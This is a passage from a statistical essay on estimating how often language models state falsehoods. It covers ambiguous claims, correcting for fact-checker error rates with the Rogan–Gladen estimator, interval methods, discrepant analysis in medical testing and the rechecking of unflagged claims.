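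Forcing a verdict gives one number, but that number depends heavily on who judges the claims. In GrayFacts, going by the published percentages, OpenAI's o1 rejected about 14 percent of the ambiguous statements when it had only instructions and 40 percent when the prompt also included nine worked examples. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 44 and 61 percent. If these shares applied to the 200 ambiguous claims above, the measured rate would range from about 0.8 to 1.7 percent, depending on the model and the prompt.

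A third category, "ambiguous", shows the uncertainty, provided that the evaluator publishes its size. Reporting "0.5 percent false and 2 percent ambiguous" lets readers work out that the false rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. Reporting only the false rate among the remaining claims, 0.51 percent, hides that range and gives a developer a reason to label awkward falsehoods ambiguous. Checkers may also disagree about which claims are ambiguous.

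Keeping every annotator's verdict preserves the most information. In the part of AmbiFC's test data with uncertainty marks, a single label for each passage would match only 67 percent of the annotators' verdicts, so a third would be lost. For this reason, Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data. Readers can then apply whichever counting rule they prefer.

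Averaging the checkers' verdicts also keeps their mistakes. Suppose each of five checkers wrongly flags 1 percent of the clearly true claims as false. Averaging would then add almost one percentage point to the estimated rate of falsehoods, just as using a single checker would. A majority vote would add almost nothing if the checkers' errors were independent, because three of them would rarely flag the same true claim. Majority voting therefore removes most random mistakes but hides ambiguity, while averaging preserves both. An evaluator who has five labels per claim can report both estimates.

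How a study counts ambiguous claims can also determine which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model has 0.8 percent clear falsehoods but only 0.5 percent ambiguous claims, so its falsehood rate is between 0.8 and 1.3 percent. Its rate is lower than the first model's only if ambiguous claims count as false. A user who wants careful wording might well prefer the second model despite its higher rate of clear falsehoods.

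### The argument that there is nothing to count

Some people would go further and reject the whole idea of a falsehood rate. Their argument has three premises:

1. Careful experts often disagree about whether a claim is true.
2. If careful experts disagree about a claim, it has no correct verdict.
3. Nobody can count falsehoods without correct verdicts.

The conclusion is that a falsehood rate measures only the checkers' opinions.

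The first premise is true of some claims, but the conclusion follows only if it is true of nearly all of them. In the example above, 98 percent of the claims have a settled verdict. Even if the other two premises were right, an evaluator could still count the 50 clear falsehoods and report a range for the claims without a settled verdict. This would give upper and lower limits on the rate, although the third premise rules out a single exact figure.

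Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Aroyo and Welty (2015) come close to defending it in *Truth Is a Lie*. They hold that outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and depends mostly on agreement, and that disagreement between annotators is "not noise but signal". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, similarly call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise.

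Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes from asking people which medical relation a sentence expresses. One sentence describes signs of a skin and tissue disease in patients with kidney failure who receive gadolinium, a substance used in medical scans. Some annotators labelled the relation a cause and others a side effect, and even experts could not reliably tell the two apart. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines made annotators agree without improving the labels, because people had to choose answers they did not really believe.

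This is good evidence that a sentence can have several reasonable readings, but much weaker evidence that truth is relative, because the annotators were judging what a sentence expresses and not whether gadolinium causes the disease. Aroyo and Welty rely on that distinction when they observe that medical experts tended to see a relation in a sentence that did not express it, because the experts knew the relation to be true. They also score individual workers and label those who consistently disagree with everyone else as low quality, which would make little sense if every answer were equally valid.

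Plank takes a more moderate view. She reserves the term "human label variation" for plausible differences and treats slips of attention as errors. She accepts that a question such as the capital of Italy has a single correct answer, and she says that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem. On this view, disagreement is a reason to examine a claim more closely, and one of the checkers may turn out to be wrong.

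Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, challenge the second premise with a game. They showed 25 T-shaped figures to eleven people, mostly lawyers and judges who specialise in electronic evidence, and asked them to judge without a ruler which were taller than they were wide. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and some pairs agreed on only 12 percent of the figures. Yet every figure's height differed from its width by more than 5 percent, so each had a correct answer that could be found by measuring. The players' accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent.

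The players in the game disagreed widely about a plain fact, so the second premise cannot be true in general. But the game does not show that disputed claims usually have a correct answer. The players disagreed because they had no ruler, and fact-checkers often have no comparable tool.

### A test on disputed legal documents

Grossman and Cormack then examined real disagreements from the 2009 evaluation of legal search software, in which a senior lawyer had overturned more than 2,600 of the first reviewers' labels. They took a random sample of the overturned labels and judged whether each document was clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable. For example, they judged a document containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" clearly irrelevant to a request about destroying evidence. They found fewer than 10 percent of the documents arguable and concluded that, for the rest, either the first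 reviewer or the senior lawyer had been wrong.

This supports the view that most disputes end once everyone has looked properly at the same evidence. So does the relabelling by Nahum and colleagues, in which discussion raised agreement between two researchers from 76 to 93 percent. But Grossman and Cormack judged the documents themselves, and both were coordinating the annual evaluation whose 2009 answer key they were defending by the time they published. The sample also favours clear errors, because the participating teams had good reason to appeal the labels they expected to overturn.

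Other studies found that a much larger share of disputes were defensible. Seo and colleagues judged 159 of their 344 disputed statements (46 percent) ambiguous, and Min and colleagues attributed about 70 percent of their freelancers' disagreements to debatable facts. Differences in procedure explain some of the gap. Seo and colleagues classed a statement as ambiguous whenever their two annotators could not agree that it was clear, whereas Grossman and Cormack counted a document as clear if they themselves thought it was. The tasks also differed, since in Grossman and Cormack's study a senior lawyer had written detailed guidelines on what counted as relevant.

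AmbiFC's annotators disagreed while reading the same passage, which is the best evidence that giving people the same material does not always make them agree. They did not discuss their verdicts, though, and some would surely have changed their minds if they had.

Even Grossman and Cormack's low figure would matter for a model that rarely states falsehoods. If 10 percent of the overturned labels were arguable, that would be about 265 documents, or 0.6 percent of the roughly 47,300 that the reviewers assessed. If the same share of a model's claims were arguable and 0.5 percent were false, the model would make more arguable claims than false ones.

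## Correcting a measured rate with known checker error rates

For claims that have a settled verdict, an evaluator who knows how often the checker errs can estimate the true rate from the measured one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the method for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

The correction is simple to calculate, but estimating the checker's false-positive rate accurately enough is hard. When the true rate of false statements is well below 1 percent, getting that estimate can take more work than having people check the model's claims directly.

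### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Collecting the terms that contain θ in the formula for the apparent rate gives

p = f + (s − f)θ

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags that the checker would raise even if every claim were true. Dividing by s − f is necessary because each extra percentage point of falsehoods raises the apparent rate by only s − f of a point. If the checker flagged true and false claims equally often, s − f would be zero and the true rate could not be estimated from the flags.

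The checker in the 10,000-claim example has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and its apparent rate was 1.395 percent before rounding. The estimator recovers the true rate exactly:

θ = (0.01395 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.00395 / 0.79 = 0.5 percent

Work on language models now uses the same formula, sometimes under other names. For instance, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also calls it the "noisy hypothesis testing" estimator.

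In practice the evaluator has only an estimate of f, and a small error in that estimate changes the corrected rate a lot. The table shows the corrected rate for different estimates of f, with the apparent rate kept at 1.395 percent and the sensitivity unchanged.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected falsehood rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.13% |
| 0.8% | 0.75% |
| 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 1.2% | 0.25% |
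| 1.5% | −0.13% |

An error of half a percentage point in f can more than double the corrected rate or make it negative. In a validation set of 400 true claims, half a percentage point is two claims.

Mistakes about sensitivity distort the corrected rate much less. An evaluator who believed that the checker caught 60 percent of falsehoods would get a corrected rate of 0.67 percent, and one who believed it caught all of them would get 0.40 percent.

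### Negative estimates and truncation at zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, f. On average, a checker should flag at least a fraction f of claims, so either the estimate of f is too high for these claims or chance has produced unusually few flags.

Many evaluators replace a negative estimate with zero because a falsehood rate cannot be negative. This practice, called truncation, raises the average result because it increases the negative estimates, which are too low, without reducing the estimates that are too high.

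Suppose many evaluators test the example's model. Each knows the apparent rate and the sensitivity exactly but estimates f from their own sample of 400 true claims. About 21 percent will get a negative estimate of the model's falsehood rate. Their estimates average 0.50 percent, the true rate, but setting the negative ones to zero raises the average to 0.59 percent. If the model never stated a falsehood, 37 percent would get a negative estimate, and the average after truncation would be 0.24 percent.

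For a single test, the bias from raising a negative estimate to zero is small compared with the uncertainty. It matters more when someone averages truncated results over many models or topics, because the errors are all in the same direction. It is better to publish the negative estimate with its interval. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, gives "<0" for such results, meaning they are inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

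In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and calibrated it on 164 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. Correcting for these errors would make any apparent rate below 3.2 percent negative, so they set such rates to zero.

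For pairs of criticisms from different human reviewers, the corrected rate was 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 7.7 percent. This implies that GPT-5.4 matched about 6 percent of the pairs and that about half of those matches were wrong. If the model had wrongly matched six of the 94 calibration pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would have been zero.

The correction hardly matters for the main comparison. Different AI reviewers made the same criticism in 20.9 percent of pairs (interval 16.2 to 25.4 percent), so they clearly overlapped more than the human reviewers did. The same calibration sample was good enough for correcting a rate near 20 percent but not for distinguishing a rate of 3 percent from zero.

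### When the checker flags nothing

When the apparent rate p is zero, the correction cannot account for falsehoods the checker missed. The estimator gives −f/(s − f), which is at most zero however many there were.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with the cart or with confirming an order.

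The language model that judged the conversations did flag such problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations. But the developers had not connected the gate to the judge's quality scores, so the gate failed a conversation only when the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Readers could not have learned this from the failure rate alone, which was zero.

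Zhang and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of zero cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. The most useful such data would measure the gate's sensitivity. If the gate were known to catch 20 percent of defective conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would suggest that fewer than about 15 percent were defective. But the gate had caught none of the 23 known defects in this batch, so even that loose limit was unavailable. Similarly, a fact-checker's finding of no falsehoods means little until someone has tested the checker on claims known to be false.

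Zhang and colleagues also apply the correction to a hypothetical case in which a similar gate reports a defect rate of 10 percent. If the gate caught 18 to 22 percent of defects and had a false-positive rate of 0 to 5 percent, the true rate would be between 29 and 56 percent. They present this only as an illustration because they had not measured the false-positive rate, and their sensitivity figure counted recurring patterns of defects instead of individual ones.

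### Three sources of uncertainty

An honest interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in p, f and s. If the checker labels n claims from the model, and the calibration sample contains m₀ true claims and m₁ false ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the sample of the model's claims, the estimate of the false-positive rate and the estimate of sensitivity. The formula treats the calibration claims and the model's claims as independent samples, as does the large-sample theory in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

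Suppose the evaluator in the 10,000-claim example has a calibration sample with 1,000 true claims and 100 false ones. The estimate of 0.5 percent then has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points and a 95 percent margin of ±0.83 points. The estimate of f accounts for 87 percent of the variance, the sample of the model's claims for 12 percent, and the estimate of sensitivity for less than 1 percent. Running the checker on an unlimited number of further claims would reduce the margin only to ±0.78 points.

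Sensitivity contributes so little because θ² multiplies its variance. When falsehoods are rare, an evaluator should therefore calibrate the checker mostly on true claims. Minimising the formula for this checker gives about 50 true claims for every false one.

Lee and colleagues propose choosing the split automatically, based on a pilot sample of, for example, ten claims of each kind. This works for checkers that err often. But a checker with a false-positive rate of 1 percent has a 90 percent chance of making no mistakes on ten true claims, so such a small pilot could not distinguish it from a checker with a rate of 0.1 percent.

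A medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows the same imbalance with real data. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study had only 32 HIV-negative participants, one of whom tested positive.

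### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

The simplest 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it can be badly wrong when the calibration sample is small. For example, if the checker makes no mistakes on 50 true claims, the formula treats f, the checker's error rate on true claims, as exactly zero and adds no uncertainty for it.

Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014, which Lee and colleagues adopted in their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

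1. Add one correct and one incorrect label to the true claims in the calibration sample, and do the same for the false claims. For a 95 percent interval, also add roughly two flagged and two unflagged claims to the model's sample.
2. Recalculate p, f, s and θ from these adjusted counts.
3. Put them into the variance formula and go 1.96 standard errors either side of the new θ, after a small shift of the centre.
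4. Cut off anything below 0 or above 100 percent.

With the calibration sample of 1,100 claims, this gives an interval of 0 to 1.3 percent for the example's model. It contains the true rate of 0.5 percent, unlike the interval of 1.2 to 1.6 percent around the uncorrected rate. But the corrected interval is also consistent with a model that never states a falsehood, or one that does so more than twice as often.

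*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found that the Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true rate as often as intended, while traditional non-Bayesian intervals missed it too often. A Bayesian interval did slightly better because it was a little shorter.

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in simulations with their example judge, which accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

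They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes, and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration sample. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can separate a strong model from a weak one when typical win rates are near 50 percent, but it would be useless for a falsehood rate around 1 percent.

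### What a precise correction costs

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the example's true rate to within ±0.25 percentage points. To keep the calculation favourable to the correction, assume that the apparent rate and the sensitivity are known exactly, so that only f is uncertain. The 95 percent margin is then

1.96 × (1 − θ)/(s − f) × √(f(1 − f)/m₀)

Setting this to 0.0025 gives m₀ of about 9,700. The evaluator needs 9,700 true claims with reference labels to pin down f.

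Alternatively, one can ignore the machine checker, give reference labels to a random sample of the model's claims and count the false ones. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/m), and the same precision requires about 3,100 labels. At the 7.50 dollars per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, the correction would cost about 73,000 dollars and the direct count about 23,000.

The direct count is cheaper because it measures an event that happens in 0.5 percent of claims, whereas the calibration measures one that happens in 1 percent, and the correction then magnifies the error by about a quarter. For the same number of reference labels, the correction is more precise only if

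θ/(1 − θ) > f(1 − f)/(s − f)²

When all the error rates are small, this is roughly θ > f/s². The checker in the example breaks even at a true rate of about 1.6 percent. At a true rate of 0.5 percent, a checker with the same sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.32 percent. *HalluPeer*'s figure of 0.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 is just under that limit, but it comes from scientific peer reviews rather than ordinary text.

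If the evaluator also has to estimate sensitivity and draws the calibration sample at random from the model's output, the break-even point rises to about 2.1 percent.

Lee and colleagues derive a similar condition for a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. With unlimited machine labels and a large calibration sample, the correction has a lower variance than a human-only evaluation when

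θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

where q is the judge's accuracy on each kind of answer. The table gives the lowest falsehood rate that satisfies this.

| Accuracy on both true and false claims | Correction beats direct counting above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16.9% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% |

If q is below about 85 percent, the correction never gives the better estimate. With very accurate judges, it does so only if the falsehood rate is at least about as high as the judge's error rate. Lee and colleagues note that the correction's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near one half, so their general case for using machine judges does not extend to models that rarely state falsehoods.

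A rough correction takes much less work than a precise one, but it can be worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. In the 10,000-claim example, the raw rate is about 0.9 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate becomes more accurate on average once f is estimated from roughly 200 true claims. Even then, uncertainty in f alone gives a 95 percent margin of about ±1.7 points, so the evaluator could not rule out the raw rate of 1.4 percent.

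The correction can also save labels when one calibration sample is used for several models. Directly labelling 3,100 claims from each of four models would take 12,400 labels, whereas calibrating the checker once takes 9,700. But the evaluator then has to assume that the checker's error rates are the same for claims from all four models.

That assumption is hard to avoid because, at these low rates, the correction is useful mainly when the calibration labels come from a source other than the audited model. An evaluator who gave reference labels to 9,700 of the audited model's claims could count the false ones and know the rate to within about ±0.14 percentage points. The evaluator could also apply prediction-powered inference, which uses machine labels to make such a count more precise.

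### Whether the error rates carry over

The estimator uses only the checker's average error rates on the model's claims, but estimates of those averages can be wrong if the calibration sample has a different mix of topics from those claims.

Suppose the checker wrongly flags 0.5 percent of true claims about well-known subjects and 3 percent of those about obscure ones. In a calibration sample with four well-known claims for every obscure one, its false-positive rate f is 1 percent. If half of the audited model's claims are about obscure subjects, the checker's f on those claims is 1.75 percent overall. A true rate of 0.5 percent then produces an apparent rate of 2.1 percent. Using the calibration sample's f, the evaluator would correct this to 1.4 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

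One remedy is to correct each group of claims separately and then combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping claims by features such as answer length. But every group needs its own calibration sample.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend items that are missing from a given catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3 percent on the MovieLens film catalogue, 7.5 percent on Yelp and 21.8 percent on Amazon, so each catalogue needed its own correction. But the MovieLens calibration sample had only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for MovieLens fell below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

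The share of falsehoods can differ between the calibration sample and the model's output without biasing the corrected rate, provided that s and f stay the same. An evaluator can therefore fill a calibration sample with known falsehoods instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true accuracy was 50 percent in the test data and between 25 and 75 percent in the calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased, and the four alternatives they compared did not. However, they gave the simulated judge the same error rates in both samples, so the simulation does not show how often real judges' error rates stay the same.

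Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives evidence that the choice of calibration sample can matter a great deal. Crayton asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to label whether each answer made an unsupported claim about them. Crayton then checked the scorer on two samples, one deliberately including many difficult answers.

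| Sample | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 550 answers, many of them difficult | 66% | 14% |
| 288 answers, balanced across models and prompts | 97% | 11% |

In the balanced sample, the scorer flagged 48 percent of the answers, while the rate based on the reference labels was 43 percent. Correcting the 48 percent with the error rates from the difficult sample would give 66 percent, increasing the error from 5 percentage points to 23.

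Another language model produced the reference labels in both samples. Its labels matched those of a second model on 94 of the 96 answers that both labelled, but the two models could have made the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. Every pair in their calibration sample included at least one criticism from an AI reviewer, so they had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for pairs written by two people. They call this assumption plausible but untested. It matters most for the human overlap of 3.4 percent, the estimate most sensitive to the false-positive rate.

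### Comparing models after the correction

Using the same s and f for two models is risky when one model's claims are harder for the checker to judge. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

On biology questions, Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with shared error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points. Someone relying on the corrected result would have been very confident that the less accurate model was better.

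The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with s − f at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Because the correction divides by s − f, a small value magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Separate calibration for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish s − f for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. On mathematics questions, though, the interval included zero, so this check showed no clear sign of a problem. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, about twice the gap in the raw scores.

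These judges were far less accurate than the fact-checker in the 10,000-claim example, whose s − f is 0.79, so dividing by it magnifies an error by only about a quarter. At low falsehood rates, however, even a tiny difference in f can distort a comparison between models. In the raw scores, a rise in f from 1.0 to 1.2 percent hid a halving of the falsehood rate. Applying the same correction to both models still hides it, because both corrected rates are 0.5 percent.

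An evaluator could test whether f differs between the models, but would need about 43,000 true claims with reference labels from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, which is far more work than counting the falsehoods directly.

In Crayton's study, a correction using separate error rates gave a result too imprecise to use. After each model's first answers, Crayton sent follow-up messages. One neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another insisted that an invented thing existed and demanded a direct answer. As measured by the automatic scorer, the insistent message raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 percentage points compared with the neutral one.

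The scorer's observed false-positive rates ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across six kinds of prompt, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. Crayton therefore calibrated the scorer separately for the two messages, using 48 answers for each. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the insistent message might have had a large effect in either direction.

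Crayton also had the reference model label 300 matched pairs of answers to the two messages. This direct comparison gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. It took 600 labels instead of 96, but it produced a usable answer and did not depend on error rates measured elsewhere. Crayton recommends the correction only when a direct comparison is unavailable or too expensive and the calibration sample is large and representative enough.

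## Rechecking labels and the choice of which claims get a second look

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts the total number of flags without changing any individual label. A more obvious remedy is adjudication, in which someone rechecks the flagged claims more carefully. When falsehoods are rare, there are few flags, so this takes little work.

In the 10,000-claim example, the checker flags about 140 claims, of which 40 are false. Rechecking all 140 at 7.50 dollars each costs about 1,050 dollars. If the adjudicators make no mistakes, they clear the 100 true claims and confirm the 40 falsehoods, and the reported rate drops from 1.4 to 0.4 percent. The true rate is 0.5 percent, so the error shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1.

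Adjudicators who see only flagged claims can remove false positives, but they never see the 10 falsehoods that the checker passed, so the remaining error always makes the rate too low. On average they report sθ, the checker's sensitivity times the true rate. For this checker, that is a fifth too low at any true rate. GPT-Researcher caught only about a quarter of unsupported sentences in the test by Huang and colleagues. With that sensitivity, the reported rate would be about 0.13 percent.

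This method at least compares an old model and a new one fairly if their falsehoods are equally easy to catch, because halving the true rate also halves the reported one. But if the new model's falsehoods are subtler, the checker might catch 80 percent of the old model's and only 40 percent of the new one's. The reported rate would then halve even if both models stated falsehoods equally often. Training a model against the checker could easily cause this, since it mostly removes the errors the checker can find.

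### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers had a long dispute about a similar shortcut, known as discrepant analysis. In the 1990s, new tests that detect a microbe's DNA became an alternative to culture (growing the microbe in a laboratory). Culture misses some infections, so a better test could look worse because it found them. Researchers therefore ran a third test, the "resolver", on specimens where the first two disagreed, and changed the culture result if the resolver contradicted it. Where the new test and culture agreed, they assumed that both were right.

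The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, advises against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9 percent. A perfectly accurate third test, used only on the nine disagreements, matches the new test on eight. Counting those eight as agreements raises the apparent agreement to 99.5 percent.

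But the two tests agree on 211 patients and are both wrong on seven of them. Six of those seven have the disease, and the revised results count them as healthy because the resolver is never used on them. The table compares the new test's accuracy, calculated from the FDA's counts, under three definitions of the truth.

| | Old test taken as the truth | After resolving disagreements | Actual condition |
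|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Discrepant analysis favours the new test because a patient can move from "disagree" to "agree" but never the other way. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would increase the apparent agreement. In this example, it would rise to about 98 percent on average.

Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, objected to the method itself as well as the size of its bias. The new test's own result helps determine which patients get the third test, and therefore who counts as ill. Hadgu thought this violated a basic principle of diagnostic testing and called the method unscientific. The FDA also lists a paper subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right" (Miller, 1998), which is about the bias.

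Defenders of discrepant analysis had claimed that it estimated specificity with little bias. The FDA's example partly supports them, since the revised estimate of 100 percent is closer to the actual 99.4 percent than the original 97.2 percent was. But the remaining error would be serious for anyone measuring a low falsehood rate. A specificity of 100 percent implies a false-positive rate of zero. The actual rate is 0.6 percent, which is larger than the falsehood rate in the 10,000-claim example.

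Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias from discrepant analysis usually makes a test look better than it is, and that it particularly affects the estimate of sensitivity when few specimens are abnormal. The same would happen with fact-checkers. Suppose a second checker labels the 10,000 claims and misses eight of the ten falsehoods that the first one missed. Settling the disagreements would reveal only the other two, so the first checker would seem to have caught 40 of 42 falsehoods, or 95 percent, instead of 40 of 50, or 80 percent.

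Several of the label audits described earlier have this weakness. In the ExpertQA audit, for example, new experts judged only sentences on which the machine checker and the original specialists disagreed. According to the FDA, such an audit can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. The unexamined agreements may contain many errors, as Huang and colleagues found when they used claims with known answers.

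Medical researchers still retest disagreements, though they differ in how they use the results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports retests of 62 disagreements. More than half stayed unresolved, but the researchers still recalculated the test's agreement on positive results, which rose to 95.3 percent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes what researchers found when they investigated the disagreements, but leaves the performance figures unchanged. This second approach keeps the useful information about individual errors without inflating the test's measured performance.

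### Rechecking a sample of the unflagged claims

The solution is to recheck some of the claims that nobody has questioned. The FDA says that unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy require a reference standard for at least some of the agreed cases. An evaluator estimating a falsehood rate can recheck every flagged claim and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The 10,000-claim example has about 9,860 unflagged claims. Suppose the adjudicators recheck 1,000 of them and find no falsehood. If a share x of the unflagged claims were false, the chance of finding none would be (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly e^(−1000x). This falls to 5 percent when x is about 3/1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if none of n randomly chosen items has a fault, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of faulty items is about 3/n.

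Up to 0.3 percent of the unflagged claims, or about 30, could still be false. With the 40 confirmed falsehoods, the falsehood rate among the 10,000 claims is between 0.4 and 0.7 percent. The two rechecks take 1,140 reference labels and cost about 8,600 dollars.

The sample will often contain one or two falsehoods, and each represents about ten among all the unflagged claims. The table shows the possible results when the checker has actually missed ten falsehoods.

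| Falsehoods found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated falsehood rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.4% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.87% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6% | 1.02% |

These limits apply only to the 10,000 claims. An evaluator who treats the claims as a sample of everything the model might say has to add sampling error. The standard error is then about 0.12 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of ±0.23 points. For a similar margin, direct counting needs about 3,100 labels and the Rogan–Gladen correction needs about 9,700.

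Missed falsehoods now cause most of the uncertainty. The checker misses a share (1 − s)θ of all claims, and the evaluator estimates that share from k rechecked claims. When falsehoods are rare, the standard error of this part is approximately

√(θ(1 − s)/k)

In the example, this is 0.1 percentage points. The false-positive rate f is not in the formula, because the adjudicators examine every flag, so f affects only how many they have to examine.

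This reverses the earlier advice to reduce false positives first. Suppose the evaluator makes the checker stricter, so that it catches 95 percent of falsehoods but wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims. It would flag about 545 claims, nine in ten of them wrongly. An uncorrected rate from this checker would be useless, but rechecking the extra flags would cost only about 3,000 dollars. The stricter checker would also miss two or three falsehoods instead of ten.

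The evaluator still has to show that so few falsehoods remain. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged claims contains no falsehoods, the upper limit on the rate among unflagged claims is 0.3 percent, no matter how good the checker is. Lowering it to 0.05 percent would take a sample of 6,000.

### Choosing the sample by risk

The evaluator can often find more of the missed falsehoods by concentrating rechecks on the claims most likely to be false, such as those the checker passed with low confidence. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the evaluator weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so that a falsehood found among claims with a 1-in-20 chance counts as 20.

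Pinterest's system applies this principle when selecting content for labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that violations made up 6 to 11 times as large a share of the sample when the system used risk scores as when it sampled by views alone. A small constant in the formula gives even the apparently safest items some chance of selection.

Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for risky items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent, but a much stronger preference made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate preference did. Under a strong preference, a violation with a low risk score is very unlikely to be sampled, and if it is, its very large weight distorts the estimate.

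Pinterest also uses one-sided rechecking, but for a narrower purpose. When the measured rate changes enough to trigger an alert, experts review the flagged items with the most influence on the estimate before the company accepts the change as real. This can expose a false increase, but it would not show that the labeller had started missing violations. The company separately has people review a random subsample of each day's items to measure both kinds of error.

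If an evaluator rechecks flagged and unflagged claims at different rates, pooling them as if they were one random sample misstates the checker's accuracy. Suppose the 1,140 rechecked claims in the example include 41 falsehoods, 40 of them flagged. A simple count would give the checker a sensitivity of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 9 percent. The correct figures are 80 percent and 1 percent, because each unflagged claim in the sample represents about ten unflagged claims in the full set.

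### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have studied this combination of many cheap labels and a few good ones for decades. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein described double sampling, in which a fallible method classifies every item and an accurate one classifies a random subsample. The estimated rate is

θ = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀

p is the apparent rate, v₁ is the share of flagged claims in the subsample that are false, and v₀ is the corresponding share of unflagged claims. The formula also applies when the evaluator rechecks every flag. In the example, it gives 0.014 × 40/140 + 0.986 × 0.001, or 0.5 percent.

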